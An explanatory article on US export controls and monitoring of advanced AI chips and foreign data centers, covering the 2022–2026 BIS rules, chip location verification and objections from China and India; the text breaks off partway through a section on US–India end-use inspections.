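# Objections to US monitoring of AI chips and data centers abroad

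## What the United States monitors abroad and how

The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models, and it attaches conditions to many of the chips it lets other countries buy. A buyer may have to disclose where the chips are, who rents computing time on them and who owns those customers, and may have to let an American inspector in. US officials say the conditions help keep sensitive technology from China's armed forces and other adversaries. Governments and commentators in China, India and other developing countries object that the conditions are an attempt to hold poorer countries back, an application of American law on foreign soil, or a form of intelligence gathering. Some liken them to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gives five recognised nuclear-weapon states different duties from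 everyone else.

### Export controls, reexports and end-use checks

Export controls are rules that require a government license before certain goods, software or technology are sent abroad or change hands there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The policy for reviewing license applications matters as much as the license requirement. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to, and others under "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open.

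The license requirement also applies outside the United States. If a distributor in Singapore ships a controlled server to Vietnam, that is a reexport, and the distributor may need a license from BIS. If a Malaysian company hands such a server to another Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer, which may also need a license. The requirement can apply even to chips that have never been in the United States. Contractors in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, and BIS claims control over them through its "foreign direct product rule", which covers goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software. National Law Review (2026) explains that such a chip remains under US control even after a foreign company builds it into its own circuit board or server.

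To find out whether buyers keep to their licenses, BIS has long relied on the end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that an item is where it should be and is used for the licensed purpose. An officer may check before the sale that the buyer exists and has premises, or visit afterwards and count the servers. BIS also had an approval scheme for foreign data centers, with more regular inspections, which it abolished in November 2026. According to Capacity, approved operators had to send BIS periodic reports, accept on-site inspections and keep round-the-clock security monitoring. An inspection covers only one building on one day, and inspectors must be let in, which in practice gives the host country (the country where the data center stands) a good deal of say.

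### Denial, monitoring and verification

Much of the argument about these rules is confused because people use one word for denial, monitoring and verification. Denial means refusing the export license, so the buyer gets no chip. Monitoring means that after a sale, the US government, or a company acting on its rules, learns where the chip is and who uses it. Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do when they count nuclear material in a state that has accepted the agency's safeguards. A BIS officer who counts servers in Kuala Lumpur is monitoring, because the duty he enforces comes from a US regulation and Malaysian inspectors have no matching right to count servers in Virginia.

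People conflate monitoring with denial because each supports the other. The threat of denial makes monitoring enforceable, since a data center that refuses to answer questions about its customers may get no more chips. Monitoring in turn helps BIS discover when a chip has reached someone to whom it would have refused a license. A single regulation usually contains both. Still, an objection to one is not necessarily an objection to the other. A government could consistently accept checks on chips it has already bought and reject a cap on how many it may buy, or the reverse. Over time, BIS has changed the US rules largely by adjusting the mix of monitoring and denial.

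### From the controls of 2022 to the China policy of January 2026

The United States at first relied almost entirely on blocking exports. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released controls on advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making the chips. BIS later said the aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts, without undercutting US technology leadership or unduly interfering with trade.

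The original test for a controlled chip had two parts: how much it could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower links. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls, and BIS dropped the link-speed part of the test. It has since relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is simple to work out:

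TPP = trillions of operations per second × the number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still used as the common unit for counting compute, performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore about 990 × 16, or 15,840. Its successor, the H200, has more memory but the same TPP.

The 2023 revision also based the license requirement on who owned the recipient, not only on where the goods were shipped. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Indonesia, for example, now needed a license just as its parent did. BIS has had to repeat the point since. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports agency guidance that the requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and that it has been in effect since November 2023.

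Companies in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it seemed that they could pay a data center elsewhere to run their work on them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than their economies would suggest. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but smuggling was hardly necessary when companies there could rent the same computing power openly. BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer.

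In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to settle all of this with one worldwide scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. The top tier held the United States and a short list of close partners. The list that JD Supra reproduces includes Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but not India, Brazil or Indonesia. The bottom tier held China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, where the presumption of denial stayed. Each country in between had a total cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with separate allowances for companies that BIS had approved.

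The scheme also involved a good deal of monitoring. In some sales to the top tier, the recipient had to certify that it would not move the chips out of the tier or rent their computing power to anyone outside it. If the planned shipments exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first chip was shipped. Cloud companies from the top tier could get a general approval to build abroad, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside top-tier countries, according to the regulation text on CustomsMobile. They also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another or building in a new one.

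The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and from US partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The replacement took eighteen months. Critics abroad still cite the tiers, which are evidence of what US officials were willing to do to countries in the middle, although no country was ever constrained by its cap.

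The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, then loosened the rules for China itself. It moved exports of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit, including the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result.

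In return, BIS asked for information and control. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait for their own chips, and that the computing power sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received in the same product. A laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples from every shipment on US soil before export, so the chips have to pass through US territory on their way from factory to customer. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and how it guards the building. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that runs a cloud service may not pass on a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) to a user not named in the license application unless BIS agrees.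 BIS reserves the right to confirm relevant parts of all this by "any methods it deems appropriate".

The relaxation covers Chinese users in China but not Chinese companies elsewhere, so a Shanghai firm may find it easier to get H200s at home than for a subsidiary in Jakarta. BIS said the conditions were partly meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, which goes well beyond keeping chips out of weapons laboratories.

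### The rule of 19 November 2026

The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, was finally published on 19 November 2026 and took effect the same day. It is an "interim final rule", so it binds companies while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that unusual credit as a sign of disagreement inside the government over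 whether to issue it.

The central provision, on renting, requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as coming from such a country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the number of these countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 15,840 TPP per chip, the number is about 758; rounding to 16,000 TPP per chip gives 750. For a chip with twice the TPP, the number would be half as large.

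The threshold applies to the computing power that these companies receive, regardless of the data center's size. If a data center in Japan has 10,000 H100s and rents 300 to each of two Chinese companies, those 600 chips count as 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If each company rents 400, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the next delivery of chips needs a license. Splitting the customers between two buildings does not lower the total if a network joins the sites into one pool. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a license as a low-volume order.

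The rule also covers chips that are already in place. If an operator bought its chips for Japanese customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. The one exception is computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for a user. The supplier must report that use to BIS.

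BIS also maintains that some of this was illegal all along. In its view, the 2023 rule required a license to ship chips to a data center abroad if a Chinese company was to use more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers such statements about past deals contestable, and whether BIS has authority over computing services at all is a separate legal question.

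The monitoring requirement appears in the notes on what an exporter "knows", quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The exporter must obtain, and be able to provide, information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, the records a business keeps on who its customers are. This must include whether people or companies from the embargoed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center cannot or will not answer, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale both read the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. National Law Review more mildly calls this a warning sign that the exporter must clear up before it ships. Under either reading, the exporter cannot ship the chips without an answer. The exporter must also ask about customers' customers, since a European firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one can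 bring the data center under the rule.

Private companies collect and pass on most of the information, so American officials do not need to enter the host country. A customer discloses its owners to the data center, the data center discloses them to the chip supplier, and the supplier keeps the records in case BIS asks for them.

A separate provision now requires a license to send most advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS imposed the requirement because it sees a higher than normal risk there that chips will reach prohibited users. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for entities that BIS has approved in advance; the other law firms' summaries name only the five. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary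 of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

BIS decides these applications case by case, weighing, among other things, how well the country's own export controls work and how far the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances therefore depend partly on how well its government cooperates with BIS. The governments have noticed the direction of US policy. The Vanguard USA mentions that Malaysia's trade minister announced, the week before the rule came out, that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

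Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need this license. For example, if a Malaysian firm and an American cloud company each order 1,000 H200s for their neighboring data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, the Malaysian firm must have a license before the chips arrive, and BIS can refuse it. The American company does not need a license, provided its supplier reports the sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

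The exception exempts the American company from BIS's veto but not from its monitoring, since BIS learns about both deliveries in some detail. Nor does the exception apply to the provision on renting, where WilmerHale finds no exemption for data centers that US companies run. If the American cloud company in Johor rents 800 H100s to Chinese customers, it is in the same position as its neighbour. But the exception still makes a large difference to anybody planning a data center, because the American company can promise its investors a delivery date while its competitor has to wait for a decision by BIS.

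### Finding a chip by the travel time of a signal

Ownership records can reveal who rents a chip, provided that the people filling them in are honest. They cannot show that the chip is still in the building. Location verification is meant to do that without a visit, and it relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. One common design works like this:

1. A server at a known address, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
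2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored in it, and sends the answer back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and notes how long the exchange took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of Kuala Lumpur. Light travels at only about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, so if the signal went by fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 km. The real distance will be smaller still, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay.

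Timing a chip's replies gives only a rough location, but that is enough for some purposes. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, and Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away. A signal from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back takes at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 25 through fibre. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little, because a delay of 30 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Shenzhen or that it is in the next street on a congested network. The usual remedy is to measure repeatedly from several servers at known locations and keep the fastest replies.

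The method has several limits relevant to the dispute. It cannot easily tell neighbouring countries apart. Johor is so close to Singapore that the difference in signal travel time is a fraction of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays would obscure. Someone who extracted the secret key from a chip could also put it on a small computer in Malaysia, which would then answer for a chip in China. Nor does the method show who is using a chip. A chip that stays in Kuala Lumpur will pass every test even while it works for a customer in Beijing, which is the practice the November rule addresses. A state that wanted to stop both smuggling and remote use would need ownership checks as well as location verification.

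### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has built software that can perform such checks. Its Fleet Intelligence service, which the company first presented in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers, appears to be a maintenance product. The operator of a data center installs a small program on its servers. The program records how busy the chips are, how much power they draw, how they are set up and what errors they report. It sends these readings to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts, where the operator can see which machines are overheating or idle. Because the program reports regularly from every server, it can also help establish where the servers are. In response to concerns about remote shutdown, Nvidia has said that the program only reads data and cannot switch a chip off. How much the readings could reveal about a customer's work is disputed.

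Monitoring is no longer optional for one group of customers. A requirement of 30 November 2026 applies to specialist cloud firms outside the United States, companies whose main business is buying AI chips and renting them out. The rule of 19 November addresses the same business.

Some members of Congress want to go further. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. As introduced, the act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to make location verification a condition for exporting advanced AI chips. It would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has reached an unauthorized place or user, or that someone has tampered with it. Supporters are now trying to pass it as part of the annual defense authorization bill, to which members often attach measures that might not get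 a vote on their own. If they fail, BIS can still require location checks in individual licenses and Nvidia can still ask its customers for them, but no statute will require them for all exports of advanced AI chips.

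## China's objection

Chinese officials make three complaints about the American rules. They say that the United States wants to hold back China's development, that it interferes in trade between China and other countries, and that chips that can be located or shut down from abroad endanger their buyers. A person could accept one of these complaints and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks the United States is free to keep its best chips from China might still object when it tells a Malaysian company which customers to serve.

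### Holding back China's development

Chinese ministries regularly accuse the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security. They object to the breadth of US controls. China also controls exports of military goods and does not dispute that other states may do so. But the chips that could help design a weapon are also used to train translation software and medical models, so a control on all powerful chips affects many civilian users, even if its purpose is military.

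The best evidence for the charge comes from American officials. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Trump administration was blunter in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It wrote that computing power brings both economic dynamism and new military capabilities, and concluded that the United States should deny it to its adversaries (passage reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025). The administration would not have needed to mention the economy if it were worried only about weapons. The licensing policy of January 2026 was also partly meant to keep the computing capabilities of destination countries below those of the United States.

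The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If that forecast is even roughly right, the November 2026 rule threatens a much bigger source of supply than smuggling.

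The January policy is also the main evidence against the charge, since a government that wanted only to hold China back would hardly have allowed H200 sales again. Slowing China is probably one American aim among several. It is harder to say whether that aim is wrong. No general rule obliges a country to sell its best products to a rival, although China has challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization. The complaint depends on the idea that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, which China has tried to write into international texts.

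### Trade between China and third countries

"Long-arm jurisdiction" is the Chinese term for a state's attempt to regulate what people do outside its territory. For example, if a Chinese company in Hangzhou rents 1,000 H100s located in Malaysia from a Malaysian operator in Johor, the rental now requires a US license because the order is above the new threshold, even though neither company is American.

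Chen Hong, who directs an institute of country and region studies at East China Normal University, objects that the United States has moved from restricting products to restricting services. He told the state-run newspaper Global Times that this turns domestic export controls into "extraterritorial control over global digital infrastructure". He also pointed to the exemption for American companies as a sign that the United States was partly seeking commercial advantage. But in the same interview he argued that the controls can make training AI more expensive in China without stopping its progress, which is consistent with his complaint about American motives but makes the harm sound smaller.

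China's complaint is strongest on behalf of the Hangzhou company, which never agreed to the conditions that came with the chip. The United States can respond that the operator in Johor chose to buy the chip with those conditions, though how far they can lawfully follow a chip is a separate question.

### The H20 summons

China's fear of chips that foreigners can control became a public dispute in the summer of 2025 over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the 2023 US export limits. The US government stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume.

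Meanwhile, American politicians had been discussing how to track exported chips. In May, Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification. The same month, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, described plans for a stricter bill, under which chips would report their location and would not start up without a proper license. In July, the White House proposed in its AI Action Plan to explore location features on advanced chips to ensure that they were not in "countries of concern".

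All of this was public, and Chinese officials were reading it. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on social media that some foreign chips and devices might contain deliberate "backdoors", hidden ways for the manufacturer to gain access. A manufacturer could use one to switch on a microphone, for example, or to collect data and send it back. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems instead.

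Ten days later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the notice, the regulator said that Nvidia's chips had been found to have serious security problems. It mentioned the American calls for tracking features and claimed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 chips sold in China and to hand over supporting documents.

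A summons of this kind is not a penalty, and any fines that followed would have been trivial for Nvidia, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) by Geopolitechs' reading of the law. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, operators of critical infrastructure in China had to stop buying its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of it.

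The same evening, an Nvidia spokesperson told the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, disagreed with both Beijing and Foster in a blog post, writing that the chips contained no kill switches and should not contain any, because hackers would eventually exploit a built-in switch.

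On 1 August, a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded convincing proof of security from Nvidia. On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, called Nvidia's H20 chip unsafe, outdated and wasteful of energy, and asserted that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. Nvidia again denied that its chips had backdoors.

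Neither the regulator nor the state media published any evidence of a backdoor that summer, such as suspicious code, a record of unexplained traffic or a laboratory test. The notice of 31 July cites what some American politicians wanted and what some experts thought feasible, but neither is evidence of what is in an H20. Nvidia had designed the chip before Cotton or Foster proposed anything. The timing is also a reason for some caution about China's motives. Geopolitechs describes growing scepticism about the H20 in China after two members of Trump's cabinet publicly dismissed it as far from Nvidia's best, and a security scare is convenient for a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

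Still, Nvidia's denial does not settle the matter for a buyer. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs software that only its maker can fully inspect, so a customer cannot easily confirm that it has no backdoor. The maker is also subject to American law. A Chinese official could accept that the H20 of 2025 had no backdoor and still worry about the chip of 2028, because Congress may have required location checks by then, and a future Congress could require more. This concern about future US requirements is a much better argument than the regulator's accusation. It has since become stronger, at least for location tracking, because Nvidia now has a monitoring service and the Chip Security Act is still before Congress.

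### The statements of 17 November 2026

BIS announced its remote access rule on Monday 16 November 2026, three days before formal publication, and two Chinese ministries replied the next day. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the foreign ministry, made four accusations, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026):

- The United States had stretched the idea of national security and abused export controls.
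- It had interfered in normal trade and in scientific and technological cooperation between China and other countries.
- It had suppressed China's high-tech industries without justification.
- It had gone against understandings that the two countries had reached.

He called all this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its rights and interests.

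The commerce ministry, which would carry out most trade retaliation, was more specific about the consequences. In the English wording given in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry repeated the charges about national security and interference, and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It asked the United States to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", but set no deadline. Some of the language was routine. In June, after an earlier US move to close what its Commerce Department called loopholes, a ministry spokeswoman had also complained of abused export controls and discriminatory measures (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)).

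Both ministries objected that Chinese companies would lose access to computing power (denial, in the terms used earlier) and that Washington had no right to decide what companies in third countries sell to them (jurisdiction). Neither mentioned location tracking, backdoors or the collection of customers' ownership records. Monitoring was the subject of the H20 affair, but the ministries did not raise it here, although the November rule requires data centers to collect far more information about Chinese customers than anyone has shown an H20 to send. One possible reason for the omission is that a Chinese company loses more by being shut out of a foreign data center than by having to provide information.

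By 1 December China had announced no countermeasure that it described as an answer to the rule. Its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, suspended for a year as part of a trade truce, was due to come back into force at the end of November. Beijing could have retaliated by letting that happen, but on 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The day before, BIS had put a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba on a trade blacklist, along with six other companies, as the Chinese-language 世界新聞網's *美國出手 Megaspeed等與黃樂相關7企業列黑名單* reported.

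Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing was being patient while the United States made up its mind. According to The Straits Times, he said that action was still possible and would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. Xi and Trump had met in Shenzhen on 19 November and were due to meet again in December, and the wider truce runs until 10 January. On 30 November China introduced export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, for all destinations. It cited national security, and The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* does not connect the measure with the chip rule. The next day the commerce ministry repeated that the curbs on remote access were meant to suppress China's AI development. China still objected, but it was not yet willing to risk the truce over the issue.

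### What China proposes instead

China set out its alternative in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, a year after the first chip controls. China calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It wants companies that provide AI products abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the host country. It also supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, with a larger voice for developing countries.

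China's later proposals put more weight on helping poorer countries build AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China, on international cooperation toward that goal. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. He named the chip shortage as one obstacle to AI development and warned against limiting AI to a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the organization to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. The principle has not changed. On the day BIS announced its rule, the foreign ministry called AI a shared asset of humanity and repeated its opposition to exclusive groupings.

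These texts are fairly precise about access and sovereignty but offer very little on verification. The 2023 initiative calls for AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace, but this concerns the trustworthiness of AI systems. Neither it nor the 2025 plan proposes that countries declare their data centers, admit inspectors or report their chips to an international body. A country that suspected another of breaking a promise about AI would have no way to find out under either text. China's emphasis on sovereignty need not rule out such measures, since it already admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It accepted those inspections by treaty, and they apply to every party.

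Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In October 2023, a group of Chinese and Western researchers met near Oxford and signed a joint statement recommending that governments monitor large data centers. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants called on governments to register AI training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. In Venice that September, they asked for research into ways for states to check the safety claims of developers and possibly of other states.

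They were speaking for themselves, and their short statements leave nearly all the practical questions open. They also did not endorse the American system. They had in mind governments that monitor the data centers on their own territory, perhaps with some way of proving the results to each other, which is very different from a chip in Shanghai that reports to an American company. But they plainly do not regard counting computing power as an American plot, and a negotiator could build on that.

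### China's own extraterritorial controls

The usual reply to Chinese complaints about long-arm jurisdiction is that China has written such rules itself. Its Export Control Law of 2020 allows action against people and organizations outside the country. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, the commerce ministry used that law against the United States in announcement number 46. The text is in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026). The first clause prohibits exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. The second contains the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The ministry added that any person or organization, from any country, who breaks these rules by passing Chinese goods to Americans will be legally liable. A trader in Singapore who resells Chinese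 germanium to a US arms maker is therefore breaking Chinese law. This resembles the American rule on reexports.

The rare-earth rules of 9 October 2025 went much further. Rare earths are a group of metals used in products such as strong magnets, and China refines most of the world's supply. According to 聯合新聞網's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026), announcement number 61 required foreign companies to get a Chinese license to send certain goods from one foreign country to another, and applications for military use would in principle be refused. The requirement covered listed products made abroad if Chinese rare-earth materials accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. For example, a Japanese company selling $10,000 worth of magnets to a German one could need a license if the magnets contained $10 worth of Chinese material. The usual American threshold for foreign products with US content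 is 25%, although the United States applies no minimum to some chipmaking equipment.

The announcement also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips. China would review case by case any applications connected with the most advanced chips or with AI of potential military use. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called the rules economic coercion of every country. A year later, the Chinese foreign ministry described the American rule in almost the same words.

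After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, China suspended the October rules for a year, so the part on foreign-made products, due to start on 1 December 2025, never applied. On 9 November 2026 the commerce ministry extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. Exporters still need licenses for seven rare earths that China began controlling in April 2025. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) points out that the ban on supplying the American military also still stands. The ministry has suspended only the second clause of announcement 46, so foreigners who help to evade the military ban presumably remain liable.

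In China's defence, its export control law allows it to respond in kind when another country abuses export controls, and observers widely took the December 2024 announcement as retaliation. In October 2025 the commerce ministry also argued that the American control list had more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one only about 900. Retaliation may justify a ban on sales to the United States, but it cannot justify making a Japanese company ask Beijing before it ships magnets to Germany, since neither Japan nor Germany had put China under the American chip rules. China was prepared to impose its controls on companies in third countries, as it accuses the United States of doing.

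One version of the objection holds that a state may never control its exports once they have left the country. China's own rare-earth rules show that it did not hold that view, at least in October 2025. But those rules have no bearing on China's other two complaints, that the United States wants to slow its development and that a chip can be shut down from abroad. Nor do they answer a Malaysian or Brazilian critic, whose government has no such rules. The Chinese rules applied when goods were shipped, whereas BIS's rule can also apply when an operator rents out machines that have been in the building for years.

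China has prepared to punish companies that obey such foreign rules. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 835, which allows the authorities to act against companies and people who help carry out foreign measures that Beijing considers an improper use of jurisdiction. Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026) reports that the Justice Ministry has invoked the decree twice, both times to tell Chinese organizations not to assist European Union investigations. The US government warned American companies on 30 November that such rules could expose them to criminal charges and seizure of assets for following US law. If Beijing used the decree against the chip rules, a Malaysian data center with business in China could face penalties from the US for serving a Chinese customer or from China for refusing to.

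## Objections from India and other developing countries

Indians objected to American controls on computers decades before AI chips existed. Their objections are more awkward for Washington than China's, because the United States calls India a partner and cannot dismiss its objections as those of a rival.

### A supercomputer and a rocket engine

In the mid-1980s the Indian government asked the American manufacturer Cray for a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. It wanted the X-MP/24, which had two processors and four million words of memory. US officials hesitated because such a computer could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. After long negotiations, the Reagan administration offered the X-MP/14 in 1987, which had the same memory but only one processor, and so roughly half the computing power. India accepted the offer and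 installed the machine at a weather forecasting center in New Delhi.

As a condition of the sale, India had to use the computer only for weather and related civilian research, and not for nuclear or missile work. Cray's on-site staff could see what it was running. BIS now attaches comparable conditions to exports of H200 chips to China.

In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build supercomputers in India, and the center finished its first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. Indians often say that being denied American supercomputers made the country more capable. That is about half true, since India built the PARAM without American permission but used processors from a British company.

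The dispute over rocket engines did more damage. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) ordered cryogenic engines, and the technology to build more, from Glavkosmos, a Soviet space agency. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and let a rocket carry heavy satellites to high orbits. The United States objected that the deal breached the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states to which neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged. Indian scientists replied that the engine was useless for a missile, because liquid hydrogen boils at −253°C and a missile cannot be kept fuelled with it for long. They also pointed out that American and European companies had offered to sell India cryogenic engines too.

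In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. Russia, which by then wanted American cooperation in space and a share of the satellite launch market, agreed in 1993 not to transfer the technology. India received seven finished engines but not the designs. It did not successfully fly a rocket with its own cryogenic engine until January 2014.

When the United States objected to a sale of Soviet engines to India, it claimed wider authority than it does over AI chips abroad, which are at least designed in America. It got its way by threatening to cut off both parties. Indian officials usually have this case in mind when they talk about technology denial.

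### The Entity List and the inspections of 2009

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That November, the US Commerce Department added around 200 Indian organizations, including subsidiaries, to its Entity List of foreign organizations. Sending certain US goods to anyone on the list requires a license. The United States lifted most of these restrictions from 2001 onward. It removed the last units of India's space agency, ISRO, in January 2011 and three nuclear organizations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, in January 2025.

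As US restrictions on exports to India eased, the dispute shifted to monitoring. US law requires the government to check that foreign buyers of US weapons use them as agreed and do not pass them on. India had accepted such checks one contract at a time. On 20 July 2009, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Indian foreign minister S. M. Krishna announced that they had agreed on a standard text governing the checks for all future purchases.

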